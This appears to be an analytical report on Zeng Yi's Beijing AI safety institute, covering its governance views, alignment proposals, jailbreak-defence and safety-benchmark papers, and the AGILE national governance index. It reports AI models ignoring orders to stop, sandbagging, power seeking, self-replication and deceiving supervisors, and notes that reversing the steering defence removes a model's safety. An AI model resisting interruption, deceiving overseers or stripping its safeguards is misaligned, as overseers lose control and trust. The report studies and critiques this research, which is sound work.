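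The institute's name is also confusing. Its abbreviation ends in AISI, the usual short form for a national AI safety institute. The institute does have national links, as its deputy director comes from a national ministry's think tank and its stated aims include contributing to national strategies and amplifying "China's voice". Some English texts call it the Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance, which can suggest that it does not exist yet, but the Chinese word translated as "Prospective", *qianzhan*, means forward-looking.

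China's government chose a different body, the national network CnAISDA, to deal with foreign safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists the network's eight founding members, which include CASIA and BAAI but not Beijing-AISI or the new Shanghai body. Zeng's team still has access to the network through CASIA, so the omission probably did it little harm. DigiChina also found an older website that used the network's Chinese name with a slightly different English one, but did not say who was behind it, so foreigners could understandably confuse these organisations.

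IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the 2024 survey that recommended BAAI for international cooperation, left Beijing-AISI off its shortlist of five institutions that foreign institutes should approach. The omission is weak evidence about the quality of Beijing-AISI's work, since the institute had only just opened. Beijing-AISI could now also be confused with the Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center, which has no obvious connection to Zeng. The city inaugurated the center in March 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026).

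### What Zeng fears, and since when

Zeng became interested in AI as a second-year student, when he watched Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, in which scientists discuss building a robot that can love. He told TIME (2023) that he decided to spend his life on "a robot that can love the human species". Since 2013 he has led BrainCog, a platform for simulating the brains of humans and other animals. TIME reports that he became more concerned about the risks of AI around 2016.

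Zeng is more consistent on catastrophic risk than BAAI's leaders. He signed both the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement that May, while Huang Tiejun signed only the letter. In July 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that there was a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements. "We haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind," Zeng said, and he thought that doing so might take decades.

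His own centres surveyed people in China about the pause letter. By 4 April 2023, 566 people had answered the anonymous online questionnaire, according to *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"*. Of these, 27.4 per cent supported the six-month pause the letter demanded, and another 5.65 per cent wanted a broader one. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* compares this with an American poll in which 51 per cent supported a pause. The questions differed, so the real gap may be smaller.

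Zeng has more often cited another result, that 91 per cent supported mandatory safety and ethics frameworks for AI models. TIME presents this as the opinion of the Chinese public. The figure probably comes from the same questionnaire. If so, TIME's description is too broad, because 92 per cent of respondents already knew about very large AI models, and people who had never heard of them might have answered differently. It is also easy to support a framework before anyone has written its rules. To their credit, though, Zeng's centres published figures showing that most respondents did not support the pause he had signed on to.

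### The United Nations as the main channel

On 13 September 2024, ten days after Beijing-AISI opened, Zeng set out his programme in *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* at a World Internet Conference seminar. He said developers mostly react to problems they already know about. He wanted them to study how a model computes its answers and to predict where it will fail. He also wanted countries to "plan ahead" together for catastrophic or existential risks, with the United Nations as the main channel.

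He added that China needed safety laboratories, research institutions and evaluation centres. The advice was useful, but it was also an argument for funding the kind of institute he had just started to run.

His argument for the UN is mainly about legitimacy. AI systems run on connected networks, so a failure in one country can reach others, and no country can guarantee that its AI is completely safe. He criticised "small yard and high fence" arrangements, American officials' term for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. In a November 2025 lecture at Peking University, he called the UN the only legitimate place where all countries have fair representation, though he conceded it is inefficient and short of resources. The lecture appears in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025). AI Safety in China reported that in the same month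 he and Ó hÉigeartaigh published a UN-centred framework for managing frontier risks.

Zeng is right that people everywhere would suffer from a catastrophe and should have a say in preventing it. But most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and either country can veto action by the Security Council. The UN can therefore do little about these developers unless both governments agree, in which case the two could start sooner on their own. A forum that is fair to nearly 200 countries may also need years to define a test, while a new model takes months to build. Zeng's position is also safe in Beijing, since Chinese diplomats favour the UN and led its 2024 resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI.

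By the 2025 lecture he sounded less hopeful. He said global AI governance was in danger of failing, and he preferred agreement on particular solutions, such as a technical standard for privacy, rather than one system for everything. He also wanted countries to keep their data at home. Those are reasonable aims, but neither would stop an AI system that had escaped control.

### Tool, partner or adversary

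In an interview before the 2025 lecture, Zeng described three possible futures for AI. It could remain a convenient tool, become a partner in human society or turn into an adversary. He thought the outcome depended partly on technology but more on how people build AI today.

In the lecture, he used ants to explain his doubts about the tool view. He said that people who ask a generative AI model about humans and ants usually get a list of uses for ants, such as medicine, animal feed or an ingredient for jam. He took this as a sign of how people think about other species. A superintelligence might see humanity much as humanity sees ants, and he asked whether people who fear such a machine had ever thought of protecting ants.

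The comparison is a fair warning about power, because ants cannot make people respect their interests, but it is weaker as an explanation of what a superintelligence would do. A model trained on human writing might well pick up human attitudes to weaker creatures. Those would include the attitudes of conservationists as well as those of people who disregard them, and its developers' later training could matter more than either.

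Zeng also told the students that AI must be treated as a tool that benefits humanity and ecology. The apparent contradiction reflects his distinction between present and future systems. He thinks today's models process information without understanding it, so "tool" describes them well enough. He objects to planning as if the word will always fit, but he has not given a test for when it stops fitting.

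Zeng also cited what he called a true military case, in which an AI system ordered to eliminate targets at all costs classed the officer trying to stop it as an obstruction and tried to attack him. He named no source. The story closely resembles one that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and soon corrected, saying it was a thought experiment and the air force had never run such a test. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence of agents doing harm that nobody asked for.

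### The Principles on Symbiosis

The 2023 symbiosis text is the fullest statement of the partner view. It calls today's AI "machine intelligence" and regards it as lifeless. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches people in every cognitive ability, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses them in every one, and says that both "have life". It describes a future society with at least nine main forms of life, including plants, artificial animals, people with brain implants and "digital humans", who would be copies of people's minds in computers.

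The drafters do not define life, and they give no argument that matching human abilities makes a machine alive. But people's duties in the text depend on whether a machine is alive. To protect its product from regulators, a company could claim that the product had come alive, or it could deny this to avoid the duties, and a judge would have no criterion for deciding.

Of the 22 principles, eleven apply to AGI and superintelligence, six to people and five to both. Some resemble the robot laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. For example, an AGI must not harm people or "sit back and watch humans being harmed", and it must protect its own existence as long as that does not endanger others. It must also obey the law. Designers should give such systems consciousness gradually, and at least as much empathy and altruism as people have.

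People should check the systems they build. They should respect an AGI's privacy unless it poses an "actual challenge to human safety", and should not threaten the survival of AGI as a group unless it poses an "extreme existential risk". People and AGI would write the laws of their society together.

Suppose engineers suspect that a superintelligent system running a power grid has begun to mislead them, but have no proof. The symbiosis principles require the engineers to verify the system, but reading its internal records might violate its privacy because they cannot yet show any actual danger. If they try to switch it off, the system may be entitled to protect itself, since no court has ruled against it. The principles do not specify which of them comes first, and they could make oversight harder in the case where it matters most.

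### Symbiosis or control

The argument for symbiosis starts from a weakness of control. People control a dangerous machine by understanding it better than it understands them, which by definition they could not do with a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton raised the same problem at BAAI's 2023 conference. A system that obeys only because people can force it to will stop obeying when they no longer can. Zeng concludes that the system needs its own reasons to protect people, and that it will find them only if it understands and cares about other beings. He adds that a new, more intelligent species is more likely to live badly with people if people live badly with other species.

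The drafters next argue that because a superintelligence would exceed people in every cognitive ability, its empathy and altruism "will also likely far surpass humans". But empathy can mean knowing what another person feels or caring about it, and a skilled fraudster is very good at the first without doing the second. Greater intelligence would probably make a machine better at reading people, and therefore better at deceiving them. Nothing in the definition of superintelligence makes it kind, so the drafters have simply assumed the good will that their society depends on.

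The drafters could fairly reply that their text also requires designers to build in empathy and altruism. But if designers knew how to make a superintelligence reliably altruistic, they would already have solved the hardest part of alignment, and sharing power with it would be fairly safe. If they don't know how, a right to privacy and survival protects a system that may be hostile. Making the system conscious wouldn't clearly solve this either. The drafters expect a conscious system to make "safer decisions based on a true understanding", whereas Huang Tiejun and his colleagues had partly treated consciousness as a danger in 2021.

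Zeng's moral point holds despite this objection. If a machine were conscious, destroying it for convenience would be wrong, and it is better to think about that before anyone builds one. He also seems to know that the good will does not yet exist, since he told the Security Council in 2023 that creating it might take decades. His signature on the pause letter fits that estimate, because a superintelligence could arrive before the work is finished and slowing down is one way to gain time.

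The Key Laboratory's plan is more cautious than the symbiosis text. Its researchers still hope to guide superintelligence toward "harmonious coexistence with humanity", but they want to combine external supervision with internal mechanisms that make the system behave well. This approach is much easier to defend, provided people keep supervising the system until they can tell whether it cares about them or has only learned to appear to.

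## Alignment and safety research at the Institute of Automation's centres

Zeng's team has so far built much more of the external supervision in the Key Laboratory's two-part plan than of the inner mechanisms, which are still mostly a proposal. The team has published two large sets of safety tests and a method, applied while a model runs, for making it refuse harmful requests more often.

### Super co-alignment

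One proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people is to have a weaker model train a stronger one. In an early experiment, GPT-4 recovered much of its ability when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) doubt that this will work for a superintelligence, because it could deceive a supervisor that cannot follow its reasoning and might have no motive to keep learning from a less intelligent teacher.

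They would still keep outside supervision. People would make the final decisions, and automated tools would search for cases where the system's values differ from human values, find the cause and correct it. But rules cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system order its medicines and forbids it to exceed the budget. If nobody wrote a rule about shortages, the system could save money by letting a rarely used drug run out. A system that understood how the shortage would affect patients might avoid it without a rule.

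Zeng and colleagues call this kind of understanding "intrinsic" alignment and want to build it in stages. A system would first acquire a sense of self, which includes perceiving its own body, accumulating experience and recognising what its actions cause. It could then draw on that experience to work out what others believe and want, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, and to empathise with them. Moral intuition would develop from these abilities, followed by moral reasoning. Zeng and colleagues take inspiration from the evolution of mammals, whose care for their young gradually extended to mates, relatives and groups. Developers would have to start while people can still control AI, teaching it much as parents teach a child.

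The comparison with mammals raises a problem, because a bear's care for her cubs makes her more dangerous to everyone else, and human groups that look after their own members have often treated outsiders badly. Copying the mechanism could copy the favouritism too, and a superintelligence might come to treat other AI systems, rather than people, as its group. Zeng and colleagues want it to discard human selfishness but do not explain how. They are more careful about theory of mind. They admit that it would help a system manipulate people as well as understand them, which is one of their reasons for keeping supervision.

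They also argue that a machine cannot think without a sense of self, and they cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". The quotation doesn't support this, because Descartes inferred his existence from his thinking and did not claim that a sense of self had to come first.

Under co-alignment, people and AI would revise their values together once AI matches human abilities, though today's systems would have no say. Zeng and colleagues propose this because they see no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values. People would then judge a system by standards it had helped to write. A system that wanted to avoid inspections might persuade its supervisors that inspections were disrespectful, and they would need some way to tell whether their values had improved or the system had persuaded them to serve its own interests. The plan includes "inviolable red lines", for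 example to protect human safety. But AI systems would also rebuild their own safety boundaries as human values change, and the plan does not specify which boundaries they may alter.

### What exists of the inner half

The super co-alignment paper contains no experiments, but cites as evidence two earlier studies led by Feifei Zhao and Haibo Tong of the same group. These studies gave AI agents versions of empathy, theory of mind and the ability to imagine themselves in another's position. According to Zeng and colleagues, the agents put others first when helping conflicted with their own interests. This is a real start because it turns a philosophical idea into something engineers can build and test. But in such experiments, the researchers decide who is in need and what counts as help. A superintelligence would have to recognise both in situations nobody designed, and would have far more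 ways to benefit from pretending to be altruistic.

The group has also applied psychology to ordinary language models. *StressPrompt*, a study listed by Beijing-AISI, found that models perform best when the wording of a task conveys moderate stress, as people do under moderate stress. The result does not show that models feel anything, since they could have learned the pattern from human writing. It may still be useful to anyone deploying a model in an emergency service.

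Beijing-AISI also says it is working with partners to build "Safe AI Foundational Models". Such a model would be the natural place to test intrinsic alignment on a larger scale.

### A dial for refusing

The group's best-documented defence is against jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request so that the model's safeguards fail. *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) changes some of the numbers inside an existing model just before it answers, without retraining it.

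A language model turns a request into long lists of numbers, one list at each of its layers. The researchers gave a model harmless and openly harmful requests and recorded these lists at the last word or part-word of each request, when the model had read all of it. In the deeper layers, the two kinds of request formed separate clusters. Jailbreaks, or disguised harmful requests, fell between them. This suggests that the disguise works by making a harmful request's numbers more like those of a harmless one. The remedy is to shift these numbers back toward the harmful cluster.

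To find out which way to push, Shen and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction along which a set of data varies most. They called the result the safety direction. Most of its entries were close to zero, so they kept only the largest 5 per cent and ignored the rest. At run time, the model's state at each chosen layer changes according to

new state = old state + α × (safety direction × mask)

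The mask is 1 for the entries the method keeps and 0 for the others, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. If a layer had only 20 numbers, the method would change one of them. With α at 2 and a value of 0.6 in the safety direction, it would add 1.2 to that number and leave the other 19 unchanged.

The method relies on harm being the biggest difference between the two sets of requests. If the harmful ones were also much longer, the analysis might find a direction for length instead. The results suggest this was not a serious problem for most of the models. Picking entries at random usually worked less well than picking the largest, as one would expect if the largest carry the information about safety.

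Shen and colleagues tested nine models with 100 harmful requests and ten kinds of jailbreak. To measure usefulness, they compared each model's answers to ordinary requests with and without the defence, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no change. The table compares their method with semantic smoothing, another defence, which rewords a request several times before the model answers.

| Model | Blocked, no defence | Blocked, Jailbreak Antidote | Win rate | Blocked, semantic smoothing | Win rate |
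|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4% | 100% | 53.5% | 83.9% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9% | 99.4% | 53.0% | 88.1% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3% | 95.5% | 51.6% | 81.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7% | 93.9% | 52.8% | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.2% | 79.6% | 52.2% | 70.5% | 27.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5% | 78.1% | 47.4% | 79.4% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 78.0% | 51.9% | 86.6% | 26.6% |

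The other two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, have almost identical figures in every column. Two models this different are unlikely to behave so similarly, so somebody may have copied a row by mistake.

On four of the seven models in the table, the method blocked more than 90% of attacks without measurably reducing usefulness. It was also the fastest defence tested, because it adds no text for the model to process. On the three weakest, more than a fifth of attacks still succeeded, and an attacker who can try several disguises would probably get through.

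The win rates may also overstate how well the method works, because they come from ordinary requests. A stronger push is most likely to affect answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a high α can make a model refuse borderline questions, and their tests show usefulness falling as α rises.

A more serious limit is that a negative α made the models less safe than they were without any defence. Customers cannot change α when a company runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can set it to zero or below, just as they can remove the model's safe behaviour with a little further training. The method therefore gives the least protection to open models, the kind that BAAI and many Chinese companies release.

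### PandaGuard and the problem of the judge

A defence can look good because its inventors chose easy attacks or a lenient judge. The group built PandaGuard to standardise comparisons between defences. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 attacks and nine defences on 49 models. The software also includes Jailbreak Antidote, but this is not an independent check because the same two researchers led both projects. It is unclear whether anyone outside the group has repeated Jailbreak Antidote's original results.

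Without any defence, attacks succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, but more than 20 per cent of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-1.7B, a very small Alibaba model. Newer models were not reliably safer, and some Qwen3 models did worse than Qwen2.5. The rates look low partly because an attack counted as a success only if the judge gave the answer the maximum harm score of 10.

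Defences cut the success rate by a third to a half, but every one had a drawback. Some used up to five times as much text, which raises a company's computing costs and makes its customers wait longer. Others lowered the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25 per cent. Shen and colleagues saw a practical compromise in simple paraphrasing, in which another model rewords the request.

Shen and colleagues' most important finding was that different methods of judging whether an attack succeeded agree poorly. One common method counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and another asks a language model whether the answer is harmful. They measured agreement between the two with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. The score was only 0.07 to 0.13. Language models used as judges agreed with each other only moderately,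 and GPT-4o was stricter than the others. A developer could therefore improve a model's score by changing the judge.

### Twenty-two models and ninety-four risks

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the group's most ambitious set of tests, appeared in February 2026 and divides AI safety into 94 risks under 20 headings. Seven cover basic matters such as privacy, hate speech and crime, along with the behaviour of agents. Eight cover industries such as finance and healthcare, and the remaining five cover science, robots, social behaviour, the environment and catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes power seeking and self-replication, which BAAI's FlagEval has largely left out.

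For many of the tests, safety researchers wrote the first examples, a language model produced variations, and people removed the poor ones. GPT-4o then judged most of the answers, and a model's score is the percentage of its answers judged unsafe. Some behaviours can be detected only by comparing answers. To test for flattery, for example, the team asked a factual question twice, the second time adding that the user believed a wrong answer, and checked whether the model changed its answer.

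Most models rarely failed the basic tests when the team directly asked for something harmful, but they did much worse on the less familiar risks. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for ten of the 22 models. The last column comes from a test of whether a model obeys when a person tells it to stop during a long task.

| Model | Country | Catastrophic risk | Social behaviour | Robots | Ignores interruption |
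|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | US | 12 | 22 | 69 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 15 | 41 | 9 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | China | 27 | 51 | 58 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 29 | 64 | 58 | 100 |
| Grok 4 | US | 30 | 56 | 56 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 43 | 56 | 53 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 43 | 64 | 60 | 11 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 50 | 66 | 37 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 56 | 59 | 59 | 33 |
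| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | China | 68 | 63 | 68 | 17 |

Tong and colleagues printed the interruption scores for Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max as 0.09 and 0.11, apparently as fractions, and the table converts them.

No model did well on every test. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score on catastrophic risk and the worst on robots, where it went along with more than two thirds of the dangerous instructions. GPT-5.2 did badly on interruption, although it gave no unsafe answers in the test of power seeking, which also covers resistance to shutdown. The power-seeking test asks questions about a scenario, while the interruption test puts the model in the middle of a task. If both tests are sound, a model can answer every question about shutdown correctly and still ignore an order to stop, which would be a strong reason to distrust written tests. But a score of exactly 100 per cent could also mean that the test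 scores some models' responses wrongly, so someone should check the individual cases before drawing that conclusion.

### What some of the scores measure

Several of the tests measure something narrower than their names suggest. In one test of sandbagging (deliberately hiding one's abilities), the team told the model that the user was on a free plan and should get worse answers to encourage an upgrade. A model that complied was dishonest to the user, but it was following instructions. The main worry about sandbagging is that a model will underperform for reasons of its own, for example to pass a safety test.

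Bluffing and feints are similar. Every model used feints in at least three quarters of the cases, but the team had set up scenarios that encouraged them, and bluffing is part of playing poker well. Each of these behaviours was tested with only 20 cases, so one answer changes the score by five points.

The results of the oversight test are harder to explain. The test uses very difficult science questions, on the theory that supervisors cannot easily spot a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro has a violation rate of 95 per cent, and the much older Qwen2.5-72B only 20 per cent. If a violation means a wrong answer, this is hard to believe, because Gemini 3 Pro had solved every university question in BAAI's tests a few months earlier. This column of results is not a sound basis for conclusions until the team explains it.

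Another weakness of the jailbreak results is that the team used five old templates from a public collection, which developers have probably trained their newer models to recognise. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to about 25 per cent of plain science requests but to under 2 per cent of similar requests with a jailbreak added. The templates seem to have triggered the model's safeguards, and a new jailbreak might have produced more unsafe answers.

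The catastrophic tests for self-replication record what a model writes, so a model could score 100 per cent by describing how it would copy itself, even if it lacked the skills that Britain's RepliBench checks. Both kinds of evidence are useful, since a model that is willing but unable to copy itself is harmless today and may gain the ability by next year.

### Chinese and American models

On average, the Chinese models gave unsafe answers to 52 per cent of the catastrophic-risk questions and the American ones to 38 per cent. The gap was about ten points for both social behaviour and robots. These averages depend heavily on which models the team picked. Three of the 12 American models came from Anthropic and did well on catastrophic risk. Without them, the gap in that category falls from 14 points to eight.

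Results differ more between individual developers than between the two countries. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better on catastrophic risk than Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4. On the basic jailbreak tests, under 1 per cent of its answers were unsafe, compared with 30 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. On requests related to weapons of mass destruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 94 per cent of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 6 per cent.

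Tong and colleagues conclude that a developer's investment in safety matters more than whether its models are open or closed. They cite the open Qwen2.5-72B and the closed Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have the same overall violation rate of 10.5 per cent. The conclusion is reasonable, but the example is a poor one, because on catastrophic risk the Qwen model failed 57 per cent of the time and Claude 18 per cent. Since 15 of the 20 headings cover basic and industrial safety, where most models do well, a regulator who looked only at the overall rate would miss the most important difference between the two.

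Although the city's economic bureau supervises Zeng's institute, the institute apparently did not favour local companies. Of the 22 models, an American one did best on catastrophic risk, and the worst was Doubao-Seed-1.8, made by ByteDance, one of the city's biggest technology companies.

### Capability, safety and the theory

Tong and colleagues argue that training a model of fixed size to reason better can use up capacity that safety needs. Their evidence is DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 specialised for long reasoning. With jailbreaks, 45 per cent of its answers on the basic tests were unsafe, against 10 per cent for the standard version. But the specialised version did better than the standard one on catastrophic risk, at 37 against 56 per cent. DeepSeek may instead have given it less safety training, or a different kind, and a single pair of models cannot show which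 explanation is right.

They also claim that catastrophic risks grow faster and faster as models become more autonomous. Their tests do not isolate the effect of autonomy, and in most model families the newer models failed less often. GPT-4o failed 61 per cent of the catastrophic-risk questions, while GPT-5.2 failed 15 per cent. The failure rate of Google's Gemini Flash models fell from 63 to 28 per cent in one generation. ByteDance's Doubao was an exception and got slightly worse.

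The three technical papers fit Zeng's account of the problem better than his proposed solution. He believes today's models follow rules about harm without understanding it. Shen and colleagues could make a model refuse more or less by changing a twentieth of its internal state, which is roughly what one would expect if safe behaviour is a shallow habit. However, better training of the usual kind might also deepen that habit, and none of these results shows that a sense of self or empathy would help.

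The group could test this by training two copies of the same model, one with its empathy mechanisms and one with ordinary safety training of the same length, and running both through its existing tests for catastrophic risk and manipulation. Another laboratory should judge the results, preferably with several judges.

### Whether developers act on the tests

It is unclear whether any developer has changed or delayed a model because of these tests. The February 2026 results cannot have caused the improvements in GPT, Gemini and Kimi, which all came earlier.

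The group publishes the code for PandaGuard and the questions for ForesightSafety Bench, so developers can run both before releasing a model. But developers can also train on the published questions, which would make a good score much less meaningful. The city has paid for part of the work through a project to build a "Safety Evaluation and Defense Service Platform" for large language models. The name suggests that officials want companies to bring their models to Beijing-AISI for testing and protection. Such a service could keep some of its questions secret and test models while there is still time to fix them.

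## The AGILE Index and other comparisons of national AI governance

Zeng Yi's group scores governments as well as AI models. Its AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, ranked 14 countries in 2024 and 40 in 2025. China came second in 2024 and first in 2025.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* that they wanted a comparison that included the leading AI countries and showed each government what it lacked. UNESCO has its own method for assessing whether a country is ready to govern AI, but in early 2024 it was concentrating on small island states, Africa and Latin America and had published no scores. The group linked every part of its index to an article of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It probably had a political motive too, because several of the best-known AI indexes come from Britain and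 the United States, and whoever builds an index decides what counts as good governance.

### Counting words in AI principles

The group's comparisons began with *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), for which Zeng and colleagues collected 27 sets of AI principles: 13 from academic and non-profit bodies, four from governments and ten from companies. They chose ten topics, such as privacy, safety and superintelligence, and listed keywords for each.

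Two documents can discuss the same topic in different words, so the researchers extended the lists with word2vec, a method that represents each word as a set of numbers and gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. The software ranked candidate words by their similarity to a keyword, and the researchers kept every word above the first one that clearly meant something else. "Fairness", for example, brought in "fair" and "unfair". The researchers counted a document as covering a topic if any word on that topic's list appeared in it even once.

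Only one of the 27 documents covered all ten topics, and most did not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security than other groups did. Governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than academic and non-profit bodies, though the sample included only four government documents. Zeng and colleagues recommended more long-term planning and a "harmonious" approach to people and machines, and both ideas reappeared in the Beijing AI Principles five months later. One of the 27 documents, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, was on CASIA's website and probably came from Zeng's group, so the researchers were partly recommending their own approach.

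They acknowledged that words can be misleading. "Race" can refer to an arms race or to discrimination, and "transparency" can serve fairness or safety. Counting words also doesn't show what position a document takes on a topic. The IEEE wrote that AI systems should not have rights equal to human rights, but the phrase "human rights" would raise its score for humanity even if it had argued the opposite. A pledge can also get the same score whether or not it includes penalties.

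### From raw data to a score

The AGILE Index uses far more than documents. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be the latest edition, expanded the list of countries and reorganised the indicators.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 4 February 2024 | 8 July 2025 (preview) |
| Countries | 14 | 40 |
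| Pillars | 4 | 4 |
| Dimensions | 18 | 17 |
| Indicators | 39 | 43 |
| Highest score | United States | China |
| Next highest | China | United States |

Both editions have the same four pillars. The development pillar covers research, computing and industry, and the environment pillar covers AI incidents and the general quality of government. The instruments pillar covers strategies, laws, standards and international agreements, and the effectiveness pillar covers public attitudes, inclusion, openness and research on governance.

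Most of the numbers come from outside sources, including the World Bank, the OECD, Stanford University, the polling company Ipsos and DBLP, a catalogue of computer science papers. For laws and strategies, the group surveyed local experts in 2024 but relied on its own desk research in 2025.

To combine papers, dollars and opinion polls, the group converts each figure to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 25 × (country's figure − average) / standard deviation + 50

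The standard deviation measures how widely the countries differ. The reports call it the variance, but their worked figures use the standard deviation. In one example from 2024, the average country had developed 32.1 important machine-learning systems, with a standard deviation of 67.0. China had 44, which is 11.9 above the average, so its score was 25 × 11.9 / 67.0 + 50, or about 54. The United States had 255, for a score of 133, which the group cut to 100.

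The American figure is so large that it compresses the other countries' scores into a narrow range. Japan scored 39 with only two systems, 15 points behind China. The group therefore repeats the calculation in rounds, each time setting aside the countries with the highest scores. This raised China's score to 65 and lowered Japan's to 15, widening the gap to 50 points. The data did not change, so the choice of method can greatly affect the scores.

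For many indicators, the group averages a country's total with its figure per person or per unit of GDP, which helps small, rich countries. It then averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars and pillars into the final score. Each pillar counts for a quarter of the score, but the environment pillar has two dimensions and the instruments pillar has seven, so an environment dimension counts 3.5 times as much as an instruments dimension. In the 2025 edition, AI incidents determine an eighth of a country's score, while a comprehensive national AI law determines one eighty-fourth, or at most 1.2 points.

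Averaging also conflicts with the group's stated principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". A country with 90 points for development and 30 for governance instruments gets the same average from those two pillars as a country with 60 for each, although the first country's governance lags dangerously behind its development. Because development counts towards the score, a country can also rise in the ranking by building data centres, without improving its governance.

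### The rankings, and why America fell

In 2024 the United States scored 72.3, China 68.5, Singapore 66.4 and Canada 64.9. South Africa was last with 34.4. In 2025 China, the United States and Germany were among the countries above 60, and the Netherlands was between 50 and 60.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient trend in AI legislation, citing the repeal of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. This is hard to accept as the main reason, because the United States had led China by 3.8 points, and under the 2025 weights even a zero for all AI legislation would have lowered its score by only about 3.6. The preview's appendix also gives the United States as an example of a country with full marks for a comprehensive AI law, though Zeng and colleagues revised the report on 30 July 2025 and may have corrected this. Much of the change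 probably came from new data, new indicators and the 26 added countries, which alter the averages behind every score.

Richer countries generally scored higher overall in both editions, but their advantage was in development and instruments. In 2025 high-income countries averaged 58 for instruments, compared with 38 for the others, but the others scored slightly higher for effectiveness, at 46 to 43. All 40 countries had a national AI strategy, and 26 had a comprehensive AI law or were working on one. Cooperation was weaker, since only 14.7 per cent of their papers on AI governance had authors from more than one of the 40 countries.

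### China's place under different weights

In 2024 China scored 82 for effectiveness, the highest of the 14 countries, followed by India with 66. The four pillars count equally, so with a total score of 68.5, China averaged 64 on the other three. Its total therefore depends heavily on its effectiveness score.

Only China scored above 66 for effectiveness, so limits on the other countries' scores can be calculated under different weights. In the table, the weight of effectiveness varies, and the remaining weight is divided equally among the other three pillars.

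| | Effectiveness counts for nothing | For 25% (as published) | For 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 64.0 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| United States | At least 74.4 | 72.3 | At most 70.2 |
| Singapore | At least 66.5 | 66.4 | At most 66.3 |
| Canada | At least 64.5 | 64.9 | At most 65.3 |
| China's rank | Fourth at best | Second | First |

China would rank behind Canada if the effectiveness pillar were given little weight, and first if it were given the most. Weighting the pillars equally is simple and makes the result harder to tune, but it is still a judgment about how much each pillar matters.

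Most of the pillar does not measure whether governance works. A country scores well if its people are optimistic about AI, its companies adopt it, its developers publish open models and its researchers write about governance. People may trust AI because their government controls it well, or because they hear little about its failures. In 2024 more than three quarters of Chinese respondents trusted AI, the highest share among the 14 countries. Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* credited "effective AI governance" for part of China's high score, but this evidence is too weak to support that claim.

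The research figures have the same problem with keywords. The 2025 edition counted an AI paper as governance research if its title contained a term such as "privacy" or "transparency", so a purely technical paper could qualify. The 2024 edition had searched titles and abstracts for words such as "policy" and then used language models to remove irrelevant papers. It found that 3 to 4 per cent of AI papers dealt with governance, while the 2025 edition put the share for 2024 at about 14 per cent. Most of that difference must come from the change of method.

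The estimate of how many AI researchers are women is also weak for China. Software inferred each author's sex from their name, and in 2024 it could not classify about 41 per cent of the Chinese authors. China still had the most balanced estimated ratio of women to men among the 14 countries.

### Laws on paper and incidents in the news

The instruments pillar mostly gives countries points for having documents. A country gets 100 points for publishing a national AI strategy and 0 for having none, and since all 40 countries had one in 2025, that indicator no longer distinguishes between them. To exclude empty promises, the group gives no points for extra versions of a strategy and uses a separate indicator that requires measurable targets or specific, workable plans. The 2024 edition listed India's Information Technology Act of 2000 among national AI legislation, but the stricter 2025 rules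 normally exclude such general laws.

There is still no indicator for enforcement, such as a count of inspections, fines or products that regulators have stopped. EU members got full marks for the EU's AI Act as of March 2025, although most of its duties did not yet apply, while South Korea got half marks for a law it had passed but not yet brought into force.

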